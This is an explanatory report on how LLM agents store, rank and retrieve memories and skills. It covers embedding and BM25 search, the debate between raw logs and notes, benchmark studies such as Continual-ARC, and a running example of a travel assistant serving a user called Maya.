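# External skill and memory stores for LLM agents: how memories are ranked, placed in context and kept consistent

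## What an external memory is and how an agent uses it

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which the model reads text, chooses an action and receives the result. An external memory keeps information from one session for use in later ones. Software around the model saves facts, records of past work and reusable procedures in files or a database, and later copies a few of them into the text the model reads. The saved collection is called the store, and each item in it is a memory. A memory that holds a reusable procedure is a skill.

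### The loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, meaning the software around the model, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, and the prompt grows with each one.

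A model's context is the text it receives for one decision. Developers measure its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the maximum length is the context window.

Nothing in this loop changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and the service that runs the model may not store the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to call the Claude models is stateless by default, so they resend the full history with every request. A beta feature lets the service store a conversation until five minutes after the last request. If the harness discards the text when the user leaves, the next session starts with no record of the conversation.

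A developer could in principle train each new fact, such as a customer's new address, into the model's weights. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation and may damage what the model learned before. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that information in weights is hard to inspect and delete.

A more serious alternative is to keep the whole history in the context. For a long time, context windows were too small for this. A table in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), updated in January 2024, lists windows from 2,000 tokens (the first Llama model, about 20 chat messages) to 200,000 (Yi-34B-200k, about 4,000 messages). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. At the table's rate of 50 tokens a message, that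 is roughly 20,000 messages, enough for many people's entire history with an assistant.

This design still needs a store to keep the text between sessions, but it retrieves everything every time. That costs money and can reduce accuracy. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, describes "context rot", a decline in how reliably a model recalls information as its context fills up. The decline is gentler in some models than in others, but Anthropic's engineers found it in all of them. A long context window also doesn't show which of two conflicting statements is current. Han and colleagues distinguish long-context work, which is about capacity, from memory, which is about deciding what to keep, when to update it and when to delete it.

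### Maya's travel assistant

Take an imaginary travel assistant that serves a user called Maya. Its store holds six memories.

| Memory | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon fact | fact, written in January | "Maya lives in Lyon" |
| Porto fact | fact, written in November | "Maya moved to Porto" |
| plan-rail-trip | skill | finds a train journey between two cities; needs the output of read-timetable |
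| read-timetable | skill | extracts departures and arrivals from a railway's timetable |
| book-cheapest-flight | skill | finds and books the lowest fare |
| write-itinerary | skill | turns bookings into a day-by-day plan |

In December, Maya writes, "Plan a train trip to Lisbon for next Friday." The trip should start in Porto, but she doesn't mention that, so the assistant has to get the starting point from the store.

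### Once round the cycle

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compresses the whole process into two equations. In slightly simplified notation:

```
action    = π(input, R(M, input), goals)
new store = U(M, input, action, feedback, reward)
```

M is the store, and R is the retrieval function, which selects the part of M relevant to the current input. π is the model choosing an action, and U covers everything done to the store afterwards.

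The cycle begins with a write. When Maya mentioned in January that she was living in Lyon, the system had to pick that sentence out of the conversation as worth saving. A fixed rule in the harness, such as "summarise every twenty messages", could have done this. Many systems instead give the model a tool for saving notes and let it decide what to save, and Du also describes newer ones that train the model to make such choices well.

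The next step is management. Du stresses that U should not only append memories but also merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete. Maya's assistant does none of this. In November its harness added the Porto sentence and left the Lyon sentence unchanged, so the Lyon fact is now a stale memory, meaning one that was true when written but that a later event has superseded.

When the December request arrives, the harness searches the store. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the whole repository from the portion retrieved at a given step. The model sees only the retrieved portion. Suppose the search returns the Porto fact and plan-rail-trip. The harness places both in the context as ordinary text, next to Maya's message. The model reads them, follows the skill, consults the timetable and proposes a train from Porto. Finally, the harness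 writes to the store again, saving something like "Planned Porto to Lisbon by rail; Maya chose the morning train."

If the search had returned the Lyon fact instead, the agent would have planned an absurd journey across three countries, and unless Maya objected, the record of that journey would also have gone into the store. The next search would then find two memories pointing to the wrong city. Du points out that an agent's actions determine what gets written to memory, which in turn shapes its later actions, so one bad write can do harm for a long time.

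### Facts, episodes and skills

Researchers usually classify memories using terms from psychology. Semantic memory holds facts, episodic memory holds records of particular events, and procedural memory holds skills. They call the context itself working memory. Han and colleagues warn against treating the analogy as evidence that these systems work like human memory. Plain words such as "facts", "events", "skills" and "context" work just as well.

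An episode records what happened, when, and how it turned out, while a fact is stored without the occasion on which the agent learned it. The two are not sharply separate, since a system can derive facts from episodes. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and from those three episodes a system derives the fact that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. Most systems derive facts this way only when a developer's rule or an explicit prompt triggers it.

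People confuse skills with tools. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure with a bounded scope, which covers when to act, how to proceed, what tends to go wrong and how to recognise that the job is done. A tool offers a single operation. For example, a railway's search interface returns trains for a date and a pair of stations. Advice on how long Maya needs to change platforms, or on what to do when the last connection has already left, belongs in a skill instead.

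Some systems store skills as program code and others as written instructions, and many combine the two. The most widespread format is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced it in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. Agent Skills, the project that now maintains the format, lists OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot among the products that support it. The file for planning Maya's train journeys might read:

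```
---
name: plan-rail-trip
description: Plans a train journey between two cities, including
  changes. Use when the user asks to travel by train or rail.
---
1. Establish the starting city, the destination and the date.
2. Run read-timetable for that date and route.
3. Discard any journey with under 15 minutes for a change.
4. Offer up to three journeys, with times and prices.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata, and the rest is the body. Agent Skills' *Specification* limits the name to 64 characters, allows only lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, and requires the name to match the folder's. The description can run to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a bad description. The description matters because agents that follow the standard load only names and descriptions at first,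 and open the body when a task requires it. The body can take any form, and the folder can also hold scripts and reference documents.

A skill file has no standard field for listing the other skills it depends on. An author could record them in the free-form metadata, but in the file above, read-timetable is mentioned only in step 2. A search that compares Maya's request with skill descriptions will not find this dependency.

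### How a search finds a memory

With four skills, the harness can show the model every description and let it choose, but this stops working as the collection grows. A skill's name and description take about 100 tokens, according to the specification, so ten thousand skills would fill a million-token window. SkillsMP, the largest public collection that Zhou and colleagues list, has more than 700,000 skills. Facts and episodes also accumulate, so most stores need a search that scores every memory against a query and returns the best few.

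The commonest method compares meanings. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically hundreds or thousands of them) built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes an embedding for each memory when it saves it and one for the query when it searches. It then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, using their cosine similarity:

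```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

Suppose the assistant needs a starting point and searches for "Where does Maya live?" Suppose also that embeddings have only three numbers, with invented values of (3, 4, 0) for the query, (4, 3, 0) for the Lyon fact, (0, 4, 3) for the Porto fact and (0, 3, 4) for the skill book-cheapest-flight. Each has length 5. To compare the query with the Lyon fact, we multiply their matching numbers and add the results, which gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. We then divide by the product of their lengths, 25, to get a similarity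 of 0.96. The Porto fact scores 16 / 25 = 0.64, and the skill scores 12 / 25 = 0.48.

Top-k retrieval returns the k highest-scoring items. With k = 1 the assistant gets only Lyon, the wrong city, while with k = 2 it gets both cities and has to work out which one is current. The scoring formula does not use the date a sentence was written. The scores here are made up, but the ordering is plausible because "lives in" is closer to the wording of the question than "moved to".

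The older method counts words. BM25, for which Han and colleagues cite a 2009 account by Stephen Robertson and Hugo Zaragoza, adds up a score for each query word that occurs in a memory:

```
score = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))
IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
```

Here f is how often the word w occurs in the memory, L is the memory's length and Lavg is the average length across the store. N is the number of memories and n is how many of them contain w. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score, and b controls how much the score drops for long memories. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. In Maya's store of six memories, a word found in only one has an IDF of ln(4.67) = 1.54, while "Maya", found in two, has an IDF of ln(2.8) = 1.03.

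For the query "Where does Maya live?", BM25 scores the two facts equally, because both contain "Maya", both are four words long, and "live" does not match "lives". If the software first strips word endings, as search engines often do, the Lyon fact also matches "live" and ranks first again. BM25 works best on exact strings, such as a booking reference or the name read-timetable, which embeddings can fail to distinguish from similar strings. Many systems therefore run both methods and combine the rankings, and Du notes that they often filter by date or type as well.

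Either way, a poor query limits what a search can find. "Plan a train trip to Lisbon" closely resembles plan-rail-trip but neither of the facts about where Maya lives. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs an error log from two sessions earlier, which may share almost no words with the question. One remedy is to have the model write its own search query first, as the assistant did when it asked where Maya lives.

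### History: three systems from 2023

Most of these ideas reached agents in 2023. *Generative Agents* (2023) filled a simulated town with characters run by ChatGPT and gave each a "memory stream", a running list of observations in plain English that recorded when each was created and last accessed. A search ranked the observations by a sum of recency, importance and relevance, measuring relevance by cosine similarity. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use that sum. *Voyager*, also from spring 2023, had an agent play Minecraft and save each working routine as code in a growing skill library. Liang and colleagues describe the library as pairs in which the key is the embedding of a skill's description and the search returns the code. The agent could take its library into a new Minecraft world and use it on unfamiliar tasks.

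MemGPT, built by Packer and colleagues, borrowed an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context served as the fast memory. When it was about 70% full, the harness sent the model a warning, and the model could then call a function to save important information. When it was full, the harness replaced a batch of messages with a summary but kept the originals in a database that the model could search. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) traces the later history of MemGPT, which became the Letta platform.

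Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 alone answered 32.1% correctly, and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5%. But GPT-4 alone was given only a summary of those conversations, so the gap mostly measures how much the summary left out. The full conversations in each test case, five sessions of about a dozen messages each, came to perhaps 3,000 tokens and would have fitted in the model's 8,192-token window.

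## What to store: full records, notes or tested procedures

MemGPT kept the original messages along with its summaries, but many systems keep only a model's notes on a conversation and discard the conversation itself. An agent that can run code can also save a procedure and test it before relying on it.

Suppose Maya told her assistant in January, "I'm living in Lyon until my contract ends in October." A full record, or log, keeps that sentence as she typed it. The note in the assistant's store, "Maya lives in Lyon", leaves out the end date, so by November it may be wrong. If the harness has discarded the conversation, no search can recover the date.

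A full log keeps everything that passed through the harness, and disk space is cheap. But the agent then has to search a file that grows with every session, and it can make errors because the file mixes abandoned plans, wrong guesses and old addresses with information that is still true. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent with a simple append-only memory scored 0.21 after facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

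Notes are quick to read, but when writing them, the model has to predict what later tasks will need. It can also record a guess as an observation, and a later session then sees the guess without the evidence that would cast doubt on it.

Read-timetable could also be stored as a tested procedure, in the form of a script. The harness could run the script on twenty timetable pages saved from past trips and compare the output with the correct departure times. This takes more work than writing a sentence, and the script records nothing about the trips themselves. It can also fail on cases the tests missed. For example, if all twenty pages came from the French railway, the script could pass every test and still misread a Portuguese timetable. And much of what the assistant stores about Maya, such as where she lives, isn't a procedure.

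### The case for searching raw logs

Some developers think agents should search their logs instead of keeping notes. Kumar (2026) argues for this in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, written on behalf of the software vendor Hatchery. The title refers to an essay by Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods such as search and learning outperform systems built on human knowledge of a domain. Kumar's agent could search the text of its own event log and query it in SQL. Kumar reports that it matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that it improved as the underlying model got stronger.

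The debate over notes versus full records is about when to compress a long history. Systems that take notes compress it before the next task is known. Mem0, for example, uses a model to extract standalone facts from each new turn of a conversation, then drops the original wording. An agent that searches a full log compresses only once it has the question and can judge which details matter.

Kumar is right that a note written from a log can't contain anything about the past that the log lacks. But the agent may still fail to find the right line in the log, or need too much work to find it. Kumar's proposal allows for this by keeping the log unchanged and deriving several layers of other views from it.

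Hatchery has a commercial interest in the result, so independent tests matter. Most of them use LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks from 2024. LoCoMo asks questions about long simulated conversations between two people, each with up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, including some about facts that changed over time. Its smaller version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question.

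In the most useful of these tests, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Luo (2026) built a deliberately simple system called Raw-RAG. It finds passages of the original history by embedding similarity, reorders them with a further scoring step and passes them to a reader, the model that writes the answer. Across LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two other benchmarks, it ranked first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, by between 0.13 and 5.53 points, though the smallest margin is negligible. More importantly, even with complete access to the rewritten memories, the reader answered less accurately than it did from the original text. Bad search can't explain that gap, so the rewriting itself must have lost useful information.

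Raw-RAG supports keeping the original text, but it doesn't test whether the agent should search for itself. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Subbiah, 2026) comes closer. On 116 LongMemEval questions, agents searched the conversation history with either embeddings or grep, a command that finds lines matching a pattern. Grep was generally more accurate, both in a custom harness and in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. But scores also depended strongly on the harness and how it presented search results to the model, even when the conversations were identical. Two vendors' scores on the same benchmark may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to memory.

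Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) report the largest advantage for logs in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, under five methods of managing an overflowing context. Their own method, GrepMem, summarises old material to free up space but also appends everything to a plain-text log that the model can search. It answered 95–97% of questions correctly on the ContextBench benchmark, where the methods that discard information reached at most 21%. On research sessions with several questions, its lead over a summarising method was smaller, at 8.8 points. The size of such a lead depends heavily on how often the questions require a detail that a summary would leave out.

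A small in-house test shows the same dependence. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Raw RAG beat our memory system on fact recall*, took 204 documents from their company's store and wrote 40 questions, each with one distinctive fact blanked out. A search of the documents returned the missing fact in its top five results 97.5% of the time. Their memory system, which merges the same documents into a graph of facts and entities, returned it 60% of the time. In 11 of its 16 failures, the fact appeared nowhere in anything the system returned. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that questions about exact names and identifiers favour exact text. The "raw" documents were themselves summaries of sessions, so the test measured the effect of a second round of compression and not what the first had lost.

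### What the conversation benchmarks leave out

LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether a system kept a fact from a conversation and can produce it when asked. Simple designs do so well on these benchmarks that they are less useful than they seem for choosing between elaborate ones. Agents built on Letta, the successor to MemGPT, reached 74% on LoCoMo with ordinary file operations, according to Aktagon's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2026). In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Zhang (2026) built a minimal memory that combines short notes with BM25 and cosine similarity and shows the results in date order. It matched the best earlier system on LongMemEval-S within the margin of error.

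Both benchmarks test whether the agent can retrieve a fact, with questions like "Which city did Maya move to?", but not whether it can use that fact in a task. A request like "Plan a train trip to Lisbon" is harder because the agent must recall Maya's city without being asked about it. Zhang wrote 100 scenarios of this harder kind, in which the agent must apply a remembered rule or pattern that the request never mentions.

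No design did best on every kind of task. LangMem, which extracts individual facts, did best when the agent had to apply a rule. Zhang's system, which summarises whole blocks of conversation, did best when the agent had to pick up a pattern from examples, because extracting facts had destroyed the form of the examples. The block summaries contained the rules and the search found them, but the model reading the summaries often failed to apply the rules until Zhang displayed them more prominently. A benchmark that only checks recall would not detect either problem.

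Coding agents provide the clearest evidence against the raw-log view. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that letting agents search transcripts of earlier sessions had no benefit on software tasks when they had other forms of context. The finding is somewhat more credible because theahura's company had built a product around the opposite belief. theahura recommends keeping track of artifacts, such as the finished code, rather than the scratch work behind them. That makes sense for software, where the code records most of what earlier sessions decided. Maya's assistant has no equivalent of a finished codebase, and she mentioned her contract only in her conversations.

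### What models choose to write down

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents note-taking as a prediction problem, because Claude must choose what to record before it sees what comes next. Several of the report's experiments test how well different models make this choice.

In one, models played the video game Pokémon Red, where progress means winning badges. The older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, recorded every battle, item and character it met, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. After 10,000 steps it had 413 memory files and one badge. Many of the files were out of date, and the model spent much of its effort searching them. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, containing strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. (Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives the number of files as ten.)

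Fable 5 is also a much stronger model and would probably have played better even without notes, so this result doesn't show that fewer notes are better. Comparing the same model with and without memory avoids this problem. In one test from the CL-Bench benchmark, an agent queries a database to answer a series of questions, each in a new session. After each answer, it receives the correct solution and may write notes. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박, 2026), a Korean developers' forum post summarizing the report, gives the average scores. Memory raised Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The older Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82, nearly matching Opus 5.5 with memory.

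The notes also changed between model generations. 杨 reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down unchecked guesses, while Opus 5 recorded verified rules, past answers and warnings about traps. Anthropic also tried telling models to record only their failures, which reduced the benefit. Checking is unusually easy in the database task because the model receives the correct solution every time, whereas Maya's assistant would learn of her move only if she mentioned it.

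In one Pokémon run, Claude recorded the wrong position for a building and kept walking into the same trap because it trusted the note. It escaped only after an offline review, in which it compared its notes with the session log and corrected the mistake. It could not have made that comparison if it had stored only the notes.

The report's experiment on company documents tests whether adding organised notes works better than searching the original documents alone. 杨 puts the collection at about 350,000 internal documents and 420 million tokens, several hundred times the size of the largest context windows. On 25 questions, Opus 5 met 53% of the grading criteria using search alone and 61% when it also had a wiki, a set of linked pages organised by topic. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, 박 reports no clear gain from the wiki. Building and maintaining the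 wiki also took extra computation.

An eight-point difference on 25 questions amounts to about two questions, so a repeat of the experiment might well show a smaller gap or none. An advantage for the wiki is still plausible, because a wiki page can combine details from twenty documents that no single search would return. Kumar, however, found that reorganising notes offline gave strong models no gain over plain logs. The two results are compatible if most of Kumar's benchmark questions were about facts stated in one place. In the wiki experiment, Opus 5 could still search the original documents, so the result doesn't support discarding them.

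### Notes and scripts in a game without instructions

A note such as "the building is north of the lake" can stay wrong for weeks because nothing in the harness can test it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines what happens when an agent stores its beliefs as code instead. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has seven numbered actions and a reset, and can tell that it has succeeded only by a rise in the score. Each game has several levels. A new level can change the layout, the objects and even the winning condition, so the player has to separate the game's rules from facts about one level.

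The first agent kept its memory as prose and, over many rounds of summarising, compressed 2,416 entries into 106. It had seen a bar on the screen and guessed that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", with nothing to distinguish it from rules the agent had tested, and treated it as established from then on.

For later agents, the harness wrote every action and resulting grid to a log file and gave the agent only the file's location. To learn anything about the game, including the current position, the agent had to write a script and run it on the log. A rule written as a script can be tested by running it on a recorded position and action, then comparing the position it predicts with the next one in the log. If they differ, the rule is wrong, or at least incomplete.

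In three runs, Claude Opus 5 cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels this way. Opus 4.7 cleared 116, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, cleared 34 to 42. These scores don't show that scripts work better than prose, because nobody ran Opus 5 with a prose memory. The scoring also encourages heavy use of the log, since each move counts against the player and running a script doesn't.

The agents wrote 2,319 scripts on levels they later cleared, and abandoned 74% of them at the next level. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level. Most scripts had details of one level built in. In one game, a simulator written for level 5 fixed the board at 19 rows and 19 columns, but the board on level 6 was a different size.

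The agents rewrote old scripts instead of reusing them. In one case, the new version kept five functions that described the game's rules and replaced the four that described the previous level. Wu and colleagues think the agent separates general knowledge from particular facts as it rewrites a script. Voyager, by contrast, keeps adding to its skill library. These agents could discard scripts because they could reconstruct anything they needed from the log.

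Scripts that had passed a test could still fail. The worst mistakes came from fixed values that were correct on one level and wrong on the next. Turning the value into a parameter fixed this, because the script would not run until the agent supplied a new one. The same fix would help Maya. A journey-planning script with "Lyon" written into it would have worked from January until she moved, and then failed. If the script requires a starting city as input, the agent has to find out where she lives now.

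Prose notes can't be repaired this way. The later agents also kept notes, which grew to more than a megabyte in the Opus 5 runs. The agents appended corrections but never removed the earlier claims, so the files filled up with contradictions. To choose between conflicting statements, the agents went back to the log.

### Continual-ARC: paying for what the agent forgot

None of these studies compares records, notes and procedures on the same tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) comes closest. It uses an earlier set of ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples the hidden rule that turns one grid of colours into another. A program generates new grids for each rule, so a puzzle returns with the same rule but a different input, and a memorised answer is useless.

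The main stream has 25 puzzles, each appearing eight times, for 200 instances in all. About four puzzles are active at any moment. A puzzle typically appears for about three instances and then disappears for about thirty. The learner sees the puzzle's label and an input grid, and can either submit an answer or ask for a demonstration, meaning another worked example of the rule. It may make up to eight wrong attempts and request up to eight demonstrations, and each costs one unit:

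```
charge = wrong attempts + demonstrations    if it solves the puzzle
charge = 16                                 if it fails
```

A learner that remembered the rule perfectly would pay nothing on a puzzle's return.

A low bill doesn't prove that anything was learned, because a strong model may solve many puzzles at first sight. Lenton and colleagues therefore run every learner a second time and wipe its memory before each instance. They call this run the reset. The share learned, L, compares the two runs:

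```
L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)
```

U is the average share of the budget that the learner used, and U₀ is the same figure for the reset. U* is the share that a learner with perfect memory would have used. That learner would use as much as the reset the first time each puzzle appears and nothing after that. A learner that remembers nothing useful scores about 0, one with perfect memory scores 1, and one whose memories do harm scores below 0.

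Suppose a puzzle appears eight times. If the agent's memory is wiped before each appearance, it uses 4 units every time, or 32 in total. With perfect memory, it would use 4 units the first time and none after that. If the agent keeps its memory and uses 4 units the first time and 1 on each of the seven repeats, its total is 11, and L is (32 − 11) / (32 − 4) = 0.75.

After the stream, they freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 instances, one with fresh grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and one with puzzles it has never seen. For each they report the share of the reset's spending that the learner saved. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-9B and a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, in a harness called prime-agent:

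| What carries over | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, new | GLM, familiar | GLM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Harness told to save one program per puzzle | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Cached demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

The cached demonstrations are a simple example of a full record. The software saves every demonstration the model has paid for and shows it again for free when the puzzle returns. The cache stores no rules or conclusions, yet it beat the notes that either model wrote in the unmodified harness. The program library adds a test to the cache. The software prompts the model to write a Python program, stores it only if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it automatically the next time the puzzle appears.

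GLM's scores during the stream follow the same order. L was 0.12 (within noise of zero) for the harness as shipped, 0.41 for cached demonstrations, 0.62 for the harness with instructions to save programs, and 0.68 for the library.

Here, tested procedures ranked first, records second and notes last, but the three also differed in how their contents reached the model. The cache and the library deliver theirs automatically, using the puzzle's label, while the notes had to pass through the harness's own selection. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries per instance, chosen before the next puzzle was known, so the right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns. It is not known how GLM's notes would have done if they had arrived every time. The puzzles also suit programs very well, because each has an exact rule and examples that can reveal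 a wrong one.

### GPT-6 Luna and the question of difficulty

Lenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses, and none measurably reduced costs as shipped. In prime-agent, an entry survived into later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which Luna never did even though the prompt explained this. hermes-agent loaded its saved skills on every return, but they contained general advice that didn't affect the cost. openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. None of the three kept the demonstrations Luna had bought, so Luna bought them again.

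Asking Luna after every puzzle to store anything that might help raised the saving on familiar puzzles to 0.42 in prime-agent, but left it within noise of zero in the other two harnesses. Detailed instructions worked much better. When the prompt told Luna to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it, the saving was between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. Luna and the harnesses were evidently capable of this, but Luna didn't store the right things without detailed instructions.

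If, within a single run, Luna did worse on return visits to puzzles it had a memory about than on return visits to puzzles it had none about, task difficulty could explain the difference even if the memories did no harm. An agent may write more about puzzles that gave it trouble, and those puzzles would be hard on every visit.

Suppose a hard puzzle costs 10 units without a note and 8 with one, an easy puzzle costs 2, and the agent takes notes only on the hard one. Returns with a note then cost 8 units and returns without one cost 2, so comparing them would make notes look harmful even though each one saved 2 units. The reset avoids this mistake because it compares each learner's cost with the cost of the same instances when the memory is wiped. Finding out whether Luna's specific memories helped or hurt would require making that comparison separately for the returns that had them.

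There are other reasons to be cautious about the harness results. Some of prime-agent's own skills, including one for refining what it had stored, failed to load during the experiments, so the test did not quite run it "as shipped". Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though it built none of the three harnesses. Most of the runs also used fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three sets of puzzles.

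### Training the model instead

No form of external memory measurably helped the learner on puzzles it had never seen. A program that solves one puzzle doesn't solve another, but the puzzles share building blocks that an agent could in theory have stored. No agent did so usefully. Qwen did no better on new puzzles even when it had all the notes and programs from GLM, which had played the whole stream with expert guidance and solved 98% of the instances.

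Changing Qwen's weights did help. Qwen played the stream, GLM supplied the reply it would have given in each situation Qwen reached, and training adjusted Qwen to imitate those replies. Qwen then saved 29% on new puzzles and 57% on familiar ones. Training on two users with different puzzles raised the saving on new puzzles to 40%, and training on four users did not raise it further.

This method needs a stronger model to learn from, and GLM had read the expert guidance, so this isn't a fair comparison between weights and notes. Part of the improvement also came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside prime-agent and 31 in a plain loop without it, so the tools were lowering its score. Giving untrained Qwen the guidance raised its score to between 22 and 33. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had also learned something about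 the puzzles.

Training can also teach a model to use an external store better. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), another vendor's study, gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained them by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 points across its benchmarks. The models learned which notes to read and when to go back to the original sources, and they kept their advantage when the notes later changed.

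## Ranking memories by similarity, age and past success

To search the store, the harness forms a query, collects possible matches, scores them and keeps the few that will enter the context. One pass is enough for Maya's six memories. In a large store, the more accurate ways of comparing two texts are too slow to run on every memory, so faster methods narrow the candidates first.

*SkillFlow* (Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos, 2025) applies such a funnel to 35,129 skills published on GitHub. GPT-4o mini writes five search queries from the task, each about a different aspect, such as the problem domain or the programming language. The harness then picks 1,000 candidates by embedding similarity. The next two stages use rerankers, models that read the query and a skill together and output one relevance score. Reranking is more accurate than comparing separately computed embeddings, but the harness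 can't compute the scores in advance. The first reranker reads 512 characters of each skill and keeps 100 skills. The second reads 4,096 characters and keeps 10. GPT-4o mini then selects at most five of those.

Later stages can't recover the right skill if it isn't among the first 1,000, so the early stages keep many candidates. The later stages are slower. In *SkillRet*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) timed a small embedding model at 21 milliseconds per query and a reranker of the same size at 831 milliseconds for 20 candidates. Reranking improved their best embedding model's results by only 1.3 points, so they suggest leaving it out of assistants that must respond quickly.

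Forming the query matters most in conversation, where a message often makes no sense by itself. Suppose Maya, who has asked about a train trip to Lisbon, adds "Make it cheaper." Used alone as a query, that message resembles the skill book-cheapest-flight. *AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts skills from a user's conversations and rewrites each message before searching. The system prompts a model to decide whether the user is still on the same task. If so, the model keeps the topic and adds the new constraint, giving something like "cheapest train trip to Lisbon". If the user has changed the subject, the model replaces the topic.

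### Why embeddings and keyword search fail on different requests

*SkillRep* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 5,400 requests and a pool of 111,247 skills. One request asks how many positive real zeros a certain polynomial has. It needs the skill for Descartes' Rule of Signs, which counts possible roots from sign changes in the coefficients, but it never mentions the rule. The median request in the benchmark contained under 5% of the content words in the skill it needed, so BM25 had little to match. Counting words of similar meaning as matches raises the share to about 24%, which gives an embedding more to match.

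Embeddings have a different weakness, which Sun and colleagues call dilution. A skill covers a whole procedure, with its steps, special cases and warnings, while a request usually concerns one part. A single embedding of the whole skill mixes that part with the rest.

Each search's score is its reciprocal rank times 100, which gives 100 when the right skill comes first, 50 when second, 33 when third, and 0 when outside the top ten. Embedding search averaged 77.3 on the fifth of requests that lost least to dilution and 56.1 on the fifth that lost most. BM25 scored higher on that last fifth than on any other.

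To check the cause, they padded the right skills with text the requests didn't need. Adding eight sections from other skills lowered the score of embedding search by 9.7 points and that of BM25 by 6.2. Adding eight copies of a section already in the skill lowered them by 1.4 and 5.7 points. This suggests that embedding search gets worse mostly because the added content is unrelated, while BM25 gets worse mostly because the document is longer.

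If plan-rail-trip grew to cover luggage, bicycles and refunds, its embedding would be less similar to that of a question about a missed connection. BM25 could still match the words "missed connection" in the text.

Whether embedding search works better than keyword search depends on the embedding model. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) compares BM25, a keyword method, with three general-purpose embedding models on three skill benchmarks. The largest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, put a larger share of the right skills in its top ten than BM25 did, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The two smaller models, BGE-large and E5-large, did worse than BM25 on two of the three benchmarks.

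### Hybrid search and score thresholds

AutoSkill runs both methods and combines their scores in a weighted sum:

```
relevance = λ × embedding similarity + (1 − λ) × BM25 score
```

The harness first rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, because a raw BM25 score has no fixed maximum. λ sets how much weight meaning gets relative to exact words. AutoSkill then keeps at most K skills whose relevance reaches a threshold. If none does, the model answers without any skill.

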